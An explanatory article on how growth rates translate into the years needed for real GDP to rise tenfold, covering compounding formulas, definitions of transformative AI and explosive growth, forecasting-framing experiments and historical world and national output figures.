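# Economic growth rates and the time to a tenfold rise in real GDP

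## What a tenfold rise in real GDP means

Real gross domestic product (real GDP) is the value of all the final goods and services that an economy produces in a year, corrected for changes in prices. An economy growing at a steady 3 percent a year takes about 78 years to multiply its real GDP by ten, while one growing at 30 percent takes just under nine. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast world economic growth of 3.1 percent for the year, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Some economists and AI researchers think that advanced AI could raise growth to 30 percent a year or more. Others expect it to add a little to output and leave the long-run growth rate roughly unchanged. The time to a tenfold rise can be used to compare these views.

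### GDP, real GDP and the growth rate

"Final" goods are those that the last user buys. In *Gross Domestic Product*, an explainer for the IMF, Callen gives the example of bread, where statisticians count the loaf, which is the final product, but do not add the flour used to make it. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) glossary entry *Gross domestic product (GDP)* defines the same total from the producers' side, as the output of industry and government less what they use up in producing it. Adding up the incomes that production generates (wages, rent, interest and profit) should also give the same total, because whatever one person spends on output another person receives.

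A tenfold rise in real GDP means that measured production has grown tenfold, but people may not be ten times better off. GDP includes the bread a baker sells but not the bread the baker makes for the family. It also excludes unpaid housework, volunteering and black-market trade, because statisticians cannot easily measure or value them. It is called "gross" because they do not subtract the year's wear and tear on machines and buildings. GDP also does not measure well-being, as Callen points out. Output can rise while people lose leisure or clean air, and the total does not show how output is distributed.

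Statisticians first collect GDP at the prices of the day, which gives nominal GDP. Suppose that a country's output was worth $1,000 billion last year and is worth $1,050 billion this year, while prices rose by 3 percent. In money, output is up 5 percent. Dividing 1.05 by 1.03 gives about 1.019, so the country produced only 1.9 percent more, and this year's output at last year's prices comes to about $1,019 billion. That 1.9 percent is the annual growth rate of real GDP: this year's real GDP divided by last year's, minus one. (Subtracting 3 from 5 gives nearly the same answer, but the shortcut fails when the rates are high.)

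Over long periods, the correction for inflation becomes large. A chart in CORE Econ's textbook *Unit 3 Aggregate demand and the multiplier model* compares British real and nominal GDP from 1980 to 2022, and the real series grows much more slowly. Inflation could multiply a country's nominal GDP by ten with no increase in output. For a single product, the correction is simple division. For a whole economy, whose products change from year to year, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis builds its real figures from chained indexes, as its *Quantity estimates* explains. These indexes raise problems of their own over a tenfold rise.

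GDP per capita is GDP divided by population. Gross world product (GWP) is real GDP summed over all countries. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, expresses GWP as the number of people in the world times their average income, so GWP doubles if either one doubles while the other stays the same. In practice both have grown. If population rises by 1 percent a year and output per person by 2 percent, GWP rises by about 3 percent. As long as population is growing, total output therefore reaches ten times its old level sooner than output per person does.

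Adding up GDP across countries requires converting it to a common currency, and the choice of exchange rate affects the total. Market exchange rates understate what people in poorer countries produce, because haircuts and other services that aren't traded across borders are cheap there. Purchasing power parity (PPP) rates correct for this by comparing how much local money it takes to buy the same basket of goods and services in each country. The IMF uses PPP rates to weight countries when it calculates world growth. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run*, which covers the years 1 to 2025, also uses them. Its figures are in "international dollars", each worth what one US dollar bought in the United States in 2021.

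### The frontier and the baseline

A poorer country can grow fast by adopting machines and methods that other countries already use, which economists call catch-up growth. A frontier economy already uses the best available technology, so its output per person can keep rising only as technology advances. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), estimates that frontier output per person has grown about 2 percent a year since 1900, with no sign of a speed-up. Population growth and catch-up growth account for the rest of world GDP growth, which totals about 3 percent a year.

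The baseline is the growth path expected without transformative AI (defined below). Davidson calls forecasts of this kind the "standard story" and includes both the view that growth will slow substantially by 2100 and the view that it will rise to 4 percent a year. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) uses "baseline" more narrowly, for the staff's central projection for the next few years, given assumptions about policy, exchange rates and the price of oil.

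### A tenfold level and a tenfold rate

"Ten times the growth" can mean a tenfold rise in the level of output or a tenfold rise in the rate of growth. In the first case, an economy that produced 100 units a year comes to produce 1,000. In the second, an economy that grew by 3 percent a year comes to grow by 30 percent, so if it starts at 100 units, it produces 130 after one year instead of 103. Either can happen without the other, as three paths from a starting output of 100 show.

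| Growth path | Output after 1 year | Output after 10 years | Time to a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent every year | 103 | 134 | about 78 years |
| 30 percent every year | 130 | 1,379 | about 9 years |
| 30 percent for two years, then 3 percent | 130 | 214 | about 62 years |

An economy that grows at a steady 3 percent a year eventually reaches ten times its starting real GDP without any change in its growth rate. If growth instead rises tenfold to 30 percent for two years and then returns to 3 percent, the economy still needs another six decades to reach that level. How soon it gets there depends on how long the fast growth lasts.

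The best-known definition of transformative AI is based on the growth rate. Transformative AI is, broadly, AI that affects the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, who worked with Davidson at Open Philanthropy, quantified this in a 2020 draft report. Annual growth in gross world product rose about tenfold, from roughly 0.1 percent before 1700 to roughly 1 percent after 1850. By analogy, Cotra counts software as transformative if it multiplies today's growth rate by ten. That would raise growth from 2–3 percent a year to 20–30 percent, and even at 20 percent the world economy more than doubles in four years.

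Cotra's definition requires only that the growth would follow if people used the software everywhere it was profitable. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Cotra also speaks of systems capable of causing a "10 X acceleration in economic growth". By this definition, transformative AI could exist while GWP grew at 5 percent, if governments kept it out of most industries. Davidson restates the definition as AI that drives GWP to grow at 20 to 30 percent, which drops the condition about use and makes the definition depend on actual growth rather than the software's potential.

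Some definitions of transformative AI set a lower threshold than a tenfold rise in real GDP. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines it by growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. That growth must reach at least three to five times the historical average. If TFP had been growing by 1 percent a year, growth of 3 to 5 percent would be enough. An economy could meet this threshold and still be decades away from a tenfold rise in GDP, so two forecasts of "transformative AI" may refer to very different outcomes.

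The two tenfolds can also fall close together when growth is fast, as a projection in the online post *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines* illustrates. It uses a curve that David Roodman, another Open Philanthropy researcher, fitted to some 12,000 years of GWP estimates, on which growth keeps speeding up. On the median path, growth reaches Cotra's tenfold rate in about 2037, when GWP is around five times its 2019 level. GWP doubles again over the next three years, reaching the tenfold level in about 2040. The post's author read these dates off a chart with a ruler and advises against using the model to predict transformative AI.

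### Explosive growth

Explosive growth means that gross world product (GWP) grows by 30 percent or more in a year, about ten times the recent rate. Unlike "transformative AI," the term doesn't specify a cause. Davidson notes that at that rate the world economy would double every two to three years, and a decade would bring about as much economic and technological progress as the past century. The comparison is approximate, since ten years of growth at 30 percent multiply output by about 14, and a hundred years at 3 percent by about 19. Britain and the United States electrified between about 1880 and 1950, which would have taken about seven years at ten times the speed. The spread of mobile phones, from the first commercial handset in 1983 to some 3.5 billion smartphone users in 2021, would have taken about four.

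*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines growth as explosive when annual real gross world product (GWP) exceeds 130 percent of its maximum over all previous years. Comparing each year with the best earlier year, instead of the one just before, excludes recoveries from disasters. Suppose that a war or a pandemic cuts GWP from 100 to 70, and that it recovers to 95 the next year. Output has grown by 36 percent, but the world is still poorer than it was before the disaster, and GWP would have to pass 130 for the growth to count as explosive. In an economy that has been growing steadily, the best earlier year is always the last one, so the definition is equivalent to growth of more than 30 percent in a year.

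Erdil and Besiroglu also specify that they mean output as statistical agencies report it, under conditions at least as good as those in today's frontier economies, with new kinds of product included and prices sampled often enough. Official statistics could therefore, in principle, confirm or refute their claim. But the claim is about a single year of explosive growth, which adds 30 percent to output, and a tenfold rise needs about nine such years in a row.

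### Why tenfold, and Russell's estimate

Writers concerned with the growth rate take the factor of ten mainly from history. The Industrial Revolution is the one acceleration everybody in the debate accepts as transformative, and on Cotra's figures it raised the growth rate tenfold. Davidson finds the same tenfold increase further back in the long-run estimates. GWP growth first exceeded 0.03 percent a year in about 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent in about 1400, and 3 percent shortly after 1900. Another tenfold increase would bring it to 30 percent. The oldest of these figures are very uncertain, which is itself a reason to use factors of ten, since errors in the data matter less when the measure is coarse.

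Those who care about the level of GDP choose ten for a different reason. A comfortable living standard in a rich country is roughly ten times the world average. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell asks what it would be worth if AI raised everyone on Earth to a respectable standard of living, which he sets, "somewhat arbitrarily", at the 88th percentile in the United States. That was about $100,000 a year in 2016, when world GDP per capita was $10,133. Raising everyone to that level would lift world GDP from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year, a factor of 9.9.

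Russell converts the extra $674 trillion a year into a single sum by taking its net present value, which counts future income for less the later it comes. At a discount rate of 5 percent, an endless yearly income is worth twenty times one year's payment, so the net present value is roughly $13,500 trillion if the whole increase arrives at once. It falls to $9,400 trillion if the increase phases in over ten years, and to $6,800 trillion over twenty years. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) repeats all three values. To grow 9.9-fold in ten years at a constant pace, the world economy would have to expand by about 26 percent a year, which is well inside Cotra's range. To do so in twenty years, it would have to expand by about 12 percent a year.

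Russell offers the sum as a ballpark figure "in very crude terms", and its simplifications mostly inflate it. It compares the AI future with a world whose output stays at $76 trillion forever, although at 3 percent annual growth output would pass $750 trillion within eighty years anyway. The $76 trillion is also measured at market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity (PPP), poorer countries' output is higher, and the gap to the American standard is much less than tenfold. Neither point undermines Russell's comparison between the estimate and investment in AI, which was tens of billions of dollars a year when the book came out and tiny relative to the possible gain.

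Russell notes that a tenfold increase has happened before without AI, over the 190 years from 1820 to 2010. That figure is for world GDP per capita. Because population also grew, total output rose by far more than ten times over the same period and passed the tenfold mark long before 2010. Russell's calculation holds population fixed, so total and per capita GDP rise by the same factor.

The earlier rise needed the development of factories, railways, electricity, computers and many other technologies. The rise Russell imagines needs no further revolutionary technology beyond the AI itself. AI systems would produce it by applying existing methods more effectively and at greater scale, until everyone had what about one American in eight already had. In lecture slides, Russell illustrates the idea with the journey from Europe to Australia, which he puts at a billion dollars and ten years in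 1800 and a thousand dollars and one day in 2020. He then proposes the same cut in cost for building houses, teaching children and training surgeons. Such a rise would be closer to worldwide catch-up growth than to faster growth at the technological frontier. Once everyone had caught up, growth could return to its old rate, with output ten times higher.

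## How a growth rate becomes a number of years

An economy that grows at a steady rate multiplies its output by the same factor every year. At 3 percent, output is 1.03 times its starting level after one year, 1.061 times after two and 1.344 times after ten. Each year's growth also applies to what earlier years added, which economists call compounding. According to an economics textbook from Macmillan, the average person overlooks this and expects an income that grows by 2 percent a year to double in 50 years, when it takes 35. The error is larger for a tenfold rise. Without compounding, an extra 900 percent at 2 percent a year would take 450 years, but with compounding it takes 116.

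### The formula and its shortcut

Write g for the yearly growth rate as a fraction (0.03 for 3 percent) and T for the number of years. A tenfold rise is complete when the product of T yearly factors reaches ten:

(1 + g)^T = 10

The unknown sits in the exponent. Logarithms bring it down, because the logarithm of a power equals the exponent times the logarithm of the base. With natural logarithms (ln), the equation becomes T × ln(1 + g) = ln 10, so

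T = ln 10 / ln(1 + g)

The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.303 and that of 1.03 is about 0.02956. Dividing the first by the second gives 77.9 years for a tenfold rise at 3 percent growth. The starting level of output does not affect the result, so a poor country and a rich one need the same time at the same rate. Replacing 10 with 2 gives the doubling time. Since ln 10 is 3.32 times ln 2, multiplying a doubling time by 3.32 gives the time to a tenfold rise. Davidson puts at least a 25 percent chance on the world economy doubling only about every 50 years by 2100, and at that pace a tenfold rise would take about 166 years.

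| Growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Time to a tenfold rise (years) | Shortcut, 230 ÷ rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 | 231 | 230 |
| 2% | 35 | 116 | 115 |
| 2.5% | 28 | 93 | 92 |
| 3% | 23 | 78 | 77 |
| 4% | 18 | 59 | 58 |
| 5% | 14 | 47 | 46 |
| 7% | 10 | 34 | 33 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 24 | 23 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 16.5 | 15.3 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 12.6 | 11.5 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 8.8 | 7.7 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 |

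The fractions of a year assume that growth is smooth within each year. In annual statistics, an economy growing at 30 percent a year would be 8.2 times its starting size after eight years and 10.6 times after nine.

The shortcut in the last column divides 230 by the growth rate in percent. It works because ln(1 + g) is very close to g when g is small, which is also the basis of the textbook "rule of 70" for doubling times. But ln(1 + g) is always a little smaller than g, so the true time is always longer than the shortcut gives. The difference is 1 to 1.5 years at every rate in the table. That hardly matters when the answer is 78 years, but at 30 percent growth the shortcut gives 7.7 years and the formula 8.8, an error of an eighth. Adding one year to the shortcut's result removes most of the error.

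The shortcut is exact for growth rates published as log changes, which are ln(1 + g) written as a percentage. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's institute, reports growth this way. Its most extreme scenario has growth of 15.4 percent in these units, which is an ordinary growth rate of 16.6 percent. If that rate lasted, a tenfold rise would take 15 years. Mistaking the 15.4 percent for an ordinary growth rate would give 16 years. The two measures are nearly equal at 2 percent and differ more as growth speeds up.

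Running the formula backwards gives the constant rate that a tenfold rise by a chosen date requires:

g = 10^(1/T) − 1

The table below also shows how the required growth rate changes if growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years. Output rises by only 10 percent in those years, so it must grow about ninefold in the remaining time.

| Years to a tenfold rise | Constant growth needed | Growth needed after five years at 2% |
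|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 55.4% |
| 15 | 16.6% | 24.7% |
| 20 | 12.2% | 15.8% |
| 30 | 8.0% | 9.2% |
| 50 | 4.7% | 5.0% |

A slow start barely matters over 50 years. Over ten years it turns a demand for 26 percent growth into one for 55 percent.

### What one percentage point is worth

The time in years is roughly 230 divided by the percentage growth rate, so an extra percentage point saves far more years when growth is slow. Going from 2 to 3 percent brings the tenfold level forward by 38 years. Going from 10 to 11 percent saves about two years, and going from 20 to 21 percent saves about half a year. Doubling the growth rate, however, roughly halves the time at any starting rate.

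A small disagreement about slow growth can therefore change the date of a tenfold rise more than a large disagreement about fast growth. Two economists who disagree over whether AI will lift growth from 2 to 2.5 percent have dates that differ by 23 years, while the dates of two enthusiasts who expect 20 and 30 percent differ by less than four. Among the fast scenarios, the exact rate matters less than whether growth gets that high at all and how long it takes to get there.

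### Population and output per person

When population grows by 1 percent and output per person by 2 percent, the yearly factors multiply, so total growth is 1.01 × 1.02 − 1, or 3.02 percent. If growth is measured in logarithms, the two rates add. Korinek and colleagues add rates in this way for their no-AI path for the United States, where 1.67 percent a year from new ideas and 0.33 percent from a growing labour force make 2 percent.

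If the population grows by 1 percent a year and output per person by 2 percent, total output reaches ten times its starting level after 77 years. By then there are 2.2 times as many people, and each produces 4.6 times as much. Output per person takes another 39 years to rise tenfold. When the population shrinks, output per person rises tenfold before total output does. If output per person still grows by 2 percent a year but the population falls by half a percent, output per person takes 116 years to rise tenfold and total output takes 156.

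The difference between total and per capita GDP matters less when growth is faster, because population has less time to change. If total output grows by 30 percent a year and population by 1 percent, output rises tenfold in under nine years. Population grows by 9 percent in that time, so output per person ends up 9.2 times higher. If a forecaster doesn't specify total or per capita GDP, the time to a tenfold rise is ambiguous by about four months at 30 percent growth and by decades at 3 percent.

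### Growth that changes from year to year

No economy grows at exactly the same rate for decades. When the rate varies, real GDP has risen tenfold once the product of the yearly growth factors, 1 + g, reaches ten. In logarithms, the yearly values of ln(1 + g) must add up to ln 10, or 2.303. A year at 2 percent contributes 0.020, less than a hundredth of the total needed. A year at 15 percent contributes 0.140, and a year at 30 percent contributes 0.262, about a ninth of the total.

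For real GDP to rise tenfold, its natural logarithm must increase by 2.303. Two years of 30 percent growth contribute only 0.525 of that. If growth then returns to 3 percent, which adds 0.02956 a year, the remaining 1.778 takes about another 60 years.

A gradual acceleration is more plausible than a sudden jump. Suppose growth is 2 percent in the first year, rises by one point a year until it reaches 15 percent in the fourteenth, and stays there. After five years, output is 22 percent above its starting level, whereas a constant 15 percent would have doubled it. After ten years, it is 1.9 times the starting level, compared with 4.0 times at a constant 15 percent. By the end of year 14, the natural logarithms of the annual growth factors sum to 1.132, so output has roughly tripled. The remaining 1.170 needed for a tenfold rise takes 8.4 more years at 15 percent. The total is about 22 years,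 compared with 16.5 at a constant 15 percent, and growth averages 10.8 percent a year. In this case alone, a prediction of "15 percent growth" without a starting date and a path leaves the date of the tenfold rise uncertain by about six years.

The order of the years doesn't affect the final level of output, since a sum is the same in any order, but it does affect how much people produce and consume along the way. For a given average growth rate, volatility delays the tenfold rise. An economy that alternates between no growth and 60 percent growth has a simple average of 30 percent a year, but each pair of years multiplies output by 1.6, while two years at 30 percent multiply it by 1.69. The alternating economy therefore takes 9.8 years to grow tenfold instead of 8.8. The same sum also covers growth that speeds up as output rises, though the forecaster then has to work out each year's rate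 from the level reached the year before.

### Level gains as years of growth

Many estimates of AI's effect take the form of a level gain: a one-off rise in output, after which growth returns to its old rate. To compare such a gain with a change in the growth rate, one can ask how long ordinary growth would have taken to produce it. For a gain of x and ordinary growth of g, the answer is

ln(1 + x) / ln(1 + g)

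Korinek and colleagues model the US economy up to 2030 as AI takes over part of its cognitive work, under three sets of assumptions to which they attach no probabilities. In the model, GDP in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI. At ordinary growth of 2 percent a year, GDP would take about 0.8, 4 and 14 years to grow by these amounts. The paper itself describes the smallest gain as "an extra ten months of ordinary growth".

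If growth then went back to 2 percent, the tenfold rise would arrive that many years sooner. Even the largest of the three gains would shorten the wait only from 116 years to about 102. To halve the wait, a level gain would have to multiply output by 3.16, the square root of ten. A gain also saves fewer years when baseline growth is faster. In an economy that grows at 3 percent, a gain of 32 percent saves nine years instead of 14, because ordinary growth would have produced the same increase sooner.

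The date of a tenfold rise depends heavily on whether growth returns to its earlier rate. In the mildest scenario, the economy is growing by 2.4 percent in 2030 instead of 2 percent. If AI has only raised the level of output and growth then returns to 2 percent, the tenfold rise comes ten months earlier. If growth stays at 2.4 percent permanently, it comes about 19 years earlier. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, largely because their model leaves out advances in robotics, so the model can't be used to tell which of these will happen. The growth rate can also rise much more than the level of output. In their extreme scenario, growth has risen to nearly eight times its normal pace, while output is only a third higher than it would otherwise have been.

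### Levels or rates

Since rates and levels convert into each other, a forecaster can begin with either. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend beginning with the level. The two economists, who consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, suggest asking how much richer people will be in 15 years and only then backing out the yearly rate. To be twice as rich by then sounds like a great deal, and it takes growth of 4.7 percent. Growth of 16.6 percent would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. (Moll and Imas write "1,000%" as rich for ten times as rich. A rise *of* 1,000 percent would be elevenfold.)

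They add that growth will pick up gradually, so it has to be faster in later years to reach the same level. If GDP grows 2 percent a year for the first five years, it has to grow 6.1 percent a year over the next ten to double by the fifteenth. They bet that most people who start from a level of GDP would arrive at much lower growth rates than people who name a rate directly.

Experiments on stock-market forecasts suggest that people answer differently when asked for a rate of change than when asked for a level. Glaser, Iliewa and Weber (2016), in *Thinking about Prices versus Thinking about Returns in Financial Markets*, asked some participants for an asset's future price and others for its return, the percentage change in the price. One multiplication converts either answer into the other, but the participants who forecast returns were more optimistic in all three studies. The gap was 2.4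 and 1.9 percentage points a month among students who saw charts of simulated assets, and 1.1 points among 212 finance professionals, with an average of 23 years of experience, who forecast the German share index DAX. The wording had less effect on students who did better on a test of reflection, which used questions with tempting wrong answers.

This result may not extend to forecasts of GDP in 2041. When Glaser and colleagues asked the professionals about the coming year instead of the coming month, the gap was 1.8 points, and the evidence for it was weaker (p = 0.079). A gap of 1.1 points a month would have compounded to about 14 points over a year, so the effect doesn't scale up with the horizon.

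Its direction may also depend on recent experience. In *Forecasting returns instead of prices exacerbates financial bubbles*, Hanaki, Hommes and colleagues (2023) ran laboratory markets in which participants' forecasts moved the price, and found that people extrapolated trends more strongly when they forecast returns rather than prices. They also cite earlier work in which return forecasts were higher than price forecasts after a rise but lower after a fall. If so, asking about rates would mainly inflate the answers of people who already see a steep upward trend.

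Another advantage of thinking in levels is that forecasters may leave more room for error. Glaser, Langer and colleagues (2005) found in *Framing Effects in Stock Market Forecasts* that people underestimated how much share prices vary, and did so more when asked about returns than about price levels.

If two equivalent questions draw different answers, at least one set of answers is wrong, but the lower answer isn't necessarily right. There is strong evidence that people misjudge levels too. *How laypeople and experts misperceive the effect of economic growth* (Christandl and Fetchenhauer, 2009) found that both groups clearly underestimated total growth at rates above 1 percent, though experts did so by less. Paying people for accuracy did not help. Econlib's *Pessimistic Bias Strikes Again?* quotes results for a true rise of 238.64 percent, equivalent to 25 years of growth at 5 percent.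 About nine in ten participants guessed too low, and only 10 to 15 percent gave an answer between half and twice the true figure. The post also raises the question of whether people would do just as badly with the growth of algae, which would mean the problem is with arithmetic rather than economics.

People underestimate exponential growth just as badly when it involves infections. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, told students at Swiss universities that a country had 974 cases and that the number was growing by 26 percent a day. At that rate, cases rise almost exactly tenfold every ten days and reach about a million after 30 days. Without a calculator, the median student guessed 15,000 for day 30, and 90 percent guessed too low.

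Asking about levels may therefore produce lower implied growth rates partly because people underestimate compounding. Someone who expects growth of 7 percent may feel that 15 years of it would make people about twice as rich. The true multiple is 2.8, and doubling in 15 years implies growth of only 4.7 percent. This objection applies only if people estimate the future level by compounding a growth rate in their heads. Someone who pictures the future economy directly, with its houses, hospitals and energy supply, does not make that error, though the picture may be wrong for other reasons. None of these experiments asked people to forecast GDP 15 years ahead in both forms, which a real test of the bet would require. For now, a guess about levels is no better grounded than a guess about rates. It is useful as a check, because a forecaster who expects growth of 15 percent a year for 15 years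 should be ready to defend an economy eight times its present size.

People judge growth most accurately when asked about time. When Schonger and Sele asked other students how long the outbreak would take to reach a million cases, the median answer was the correct 30 days. Only 42 percent of those told the growth rate overestimated the time, and this fell to 21 percent among those told instead that cases "double every three days." Asking about time also helped students judge the effect of slower growth. Cutting the daily rate from 26 to 9 percent would prevent about 985,000 cases within the month, but the median estimate from students given the growth rates was 8,600. Students asked instead how much time the country would gain before it reached a million cases gave a median answer of 60 days, close to the correct 50. Asking about time helped less at the slower rate. At 9 percent a day, 54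 percent of those told the growth rate overestimated the time to a million cases, compared with 28 percent of those told the doubling time.

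## How long past tenfold rises took

In 1820 the world economy produced about $695 billion worth of goods and services a year, at 1990 prices. Output reached ten times that level in about 1956, some 136 years later. These figures come from economic historians, because only ten countries had official estimates of national income before the Second World War. The best-known estimates are by Angus Maddison, a British economist who combined studies of single countries into figures for the whole world. Maddison (2003), in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, lists population, along with total output and output per person in 1990 international dollars.

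### World output since 1820

Maddison's world totals cover only a few benchmark years, including 1820, 1870, 1913, 1950, 1973 and 2001, so dating a tenfold rise that ended between two of them requires assuming steady growth from one to the next. Ten times the output of 1820 is $6,953 billion. World output was $5,330 billion in 1950 and grew by 4.9 percent a year until 1973. At that rate, the remaining 30.5 percent rise to ten times the 1820 level took ln(1.305)/ln(1.049), or 5.6 years.

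The tenfold rise that began in 1950 ended after 2001, Maddison's last benchmark year. World output was then seven times its 1950 level, so it had another 43 percent to grow. NCB Capital Markets' *IMF Cuts the Outlook for Global Growth* quotes an IMF average of 3.7 percent a year for 2000 to 2019. At that rate, the remaining growth would have taken ten years, until about 2011. A later revision of Maddison's work supports this date. *GDP per capita since 1820* (Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden, 2014), a chapter in an OECD book, puts world output per person in 2010 at $7,890. Multiplying that by the 6.9 billion people then alive gives about $54 trillion, 10.2 times Maddison's total for 1950.

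| Starting year | World GDP at the start (billion 1990 dollars) | Tenfold level reached | Years taken | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 695 | about 1956 | 136 | 1.7% |
| 1870 | 1,113 | about 1965 | 95 | 2.4% |
| 1913 | 2,732 | about 1991 | 78 | 3.0% |
| 1950 | 5,330 | about 2011 | 61 | 3.8% |

These four periods overlap, so they are not four independent observations. The last two both include the whole boom of 1950 to 1973, when world output tripled. On a logarithmic scale, tripling is 48 percent of a tenfold rise. The rise that began in 1913 had covered only 29 percent on the same scale by 1950, after two world wars and the Depression.

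The time world output takes to rise tenfold has probably stopped getting shorter. Output grew 2.3-fold between 1973 and 2001. If it has grown by about 3.5 percent a year since then, it was 5.3 times its 1973 level by 2025. Growing at 3.1 percent a year from then on, it would reach ten times its 1973 level in about 2046. That rise would have taken 73 years, 12 years longer than the one that began in 1950.

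Tenfold rises took different lengths of time because growth rates varied between periods, according to Maddison's figures. Growth before 1820 was so slow that the tenfold rise that began in 1500 took about 400 years.

| Period | World GDP | World GDP per person | US GDP | US GDP per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | 0.9% | 0.5% | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 1.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 0.9% | 2.8% | 1.6% |
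| 1950–1973 | 4.9% | 2.9% | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| 1973–2001 | 3.1% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.9% |

The World Bank's annual series starts in 1960. According to Statistics Times, it shows world GDP rising 8.4-fold in 63 years, from $11.07 trillion in 1960 to $92.83 trillion in 2023, at 2015 prices. Trading Economics reports that world output grew by 2.9 percent in 2024. If growth stays a little below that, the series will reach the tenfold level in about 2030, after 70 years. In Maddison's figures, carried forward at 3.5 percent a year, the same rise takes about 65 years and ends around 2025. The two series differ because the World Bank converts currencies at market exchange rates, which give less weight to poorer countries, and many of the fastest-growing economies since 1960, above all China, have been poor.

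The same difference in weights explains much of the gap between growth forecasts. In October 2026 the IMF, which uses PPP weights, put world growth at 3.5 percent for 2025 and 3.1 percent for 2026, as ABC News reported. It expected 3.4 percent in 2027, according to Times of Oman's *IMF projects global economic growth of 3.1% in 2026* (2026). In June the World Bank, which weights countries by market exchange rates, had forecast 2.5 percent for 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *World Bank warns the 2020s are becoming a 'lost decade'*, called that the weakest pace outside a recession in nearly 20 years. A tenfold rise would take 75 years at a steady 3.1 percent and 93 years at 2.5 percent.

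World output has not grown at close to an explosive rate in any year with official annual data. In the series that Trading Economics uses, growth since 1961 was highest in 1964, at 6.6 percent, and lowest in 2020, when output fell by 2.8 percent.

### Output per person

Population growth accounted for part of each of these rises. The world's population grew from 1.04 billion in 1820 to 6.15 billion in 2001, so output per person rose much more slowly than total output.

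World output per person was $667 in 1820 and $6,049 in 2001, by Maddison's figures. Bolt and colleagues' figures imply that it grew 2.85 percent a year over the following decade. At that rate, it reached ten times its 1820 level in about 2005. The tenfold rise therefore took about 185 years, nearly half a century longer than the tenfold rise in total output.

Bolt and colleagues write that world GDP per capita rose by a factor of ten between 1820 and 2010, the same 190 years that Russell uses. Their own table has it rising from $605 to $7,890, which is thirteenfold. The text elsewhere compares averages for whole decades, $650 in the 1820s and almost $7,000 in the 2000s, and these do give a factor of nearly eleven. On the figures in the table, the tenfold level came in about 2001, after 181 years. The chapter also dates three successive doublings to 1900, 1956 and 1991. (It gives 45 years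 for the last one, but those dates are 35 years apart.)

A count that starts in 1820 includes half a century in which world output per person grew by only 0.5 percent a year. If the count starts in 1870 instead, the tenfold rise took about 143 years and finished around 2013. By 2025, world output per person had reached only about seven times its 1913 level.

World output per person has risen far less than tenfold since 1960. FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for the World*, a World Bank series on the website of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, starts at $3,664 in 1960, in 2010 dollars. A slightly earlier release on FRED gives $11,852 for 2024. That is a 3.2-fold rise in 64 years, or 1.85 percent a year. At that pace, a tenfold rise takes 126 years.

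Britain and the United States have been at or near the technological frontier for most of the past two centuries, so little of their growth came from catching up with richer countries. British output per person was $2,074 in 1820 and had risen tenfold by about 1999, 179 years later. US output per person was $2,445 in 1870 and had risen tenfold by 1992, about 122 years later.

| Series | Starting year | Tenfold level reached | Years taken |
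|---|---|---|---|
| World GDP per person | 1820 | 2001–2005 | 181–185 |
| World GDP per person | 1870 | about 2013 | 143 |
| British GDP per person | 1820 | about 1999 | 179 |
| US GDP per person | 1820 | about 1966 | 146 |
| US GDP per person | 1870 | about 1992 | 122 |
| US total GDP | 1820 | about 1876 | 56 |
| US total GDP | 1870 | about 1941 | 71 |
| US total GDP | 1913 | about 1986 | 73 |

Total US output rose tenfold in the 56 years after 1820. World output has never risen tenfold that quickly. Immigration, high birth rates and westward expansion caused most of this growth. The population more than quadrupled, while output per person only slightly more than doubled. Total output can therefore grow tenfold in a couple of generations even when technology advances slowly, if the number of workers grows fast enough.

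Interpolation also misdates the tenfold rise in total US output that began in 1870. Output reached the tenfold level in about 1941, roughly five years later than steady growth between the 1913 and 1950 benchmarks would imply, because growth in that interval was far from steady. Bolt and colleagues put US output per person at $7,010 in 1940. With some 132 million inhabitants, the country's total output that year was 9.4 times its 1870 level.

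### The starting year

A tenfold rise that starts in a slump looks faster than it should, because the economy can recover part of its lost output by putting idle workers and machines back to work. According to official US figures, output per person in 2025 was roughly ten times its 1933 level. That rise took 92 years, 30 fewer than the one that began in 1870, which might suggest that American growth has sped up.

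But 1933 was the bottom of the Depression, when output per person was more than a quarter below its 1929 level. Output per person in 2025 was only about seven times the 1929 level. If it grows at 2 percent a year, it will reach ten times that level in about 2042, after some 113 years. Starting from 1929 instead of 1933 therefore adds about 21 years to the time taken.

Japan is a more extreme case. Output per person fell from $2,874 in 1940 to $1,921 in 1950, after defeat in the war. It reached ten times the 1950 level in the early 1990s, after a little over 40 years, but in 2010, after 70 years, it was still only 7.6 times the 1940 level. Measuring from 1950 counts the repair of war damage as growth.

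To avoid this, one can start and finish at similar points in the business cycle, such as two peaks, or average several years at each end. Maddison's 1913 benchmark is a good starting year because it was the last full year of peace before the First World War. His 1950 benchmark is doubtful for countries that the Second World War had devastated, and this may also have shortened the world's 61-year rise a little.

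### How far to trust the historical figures

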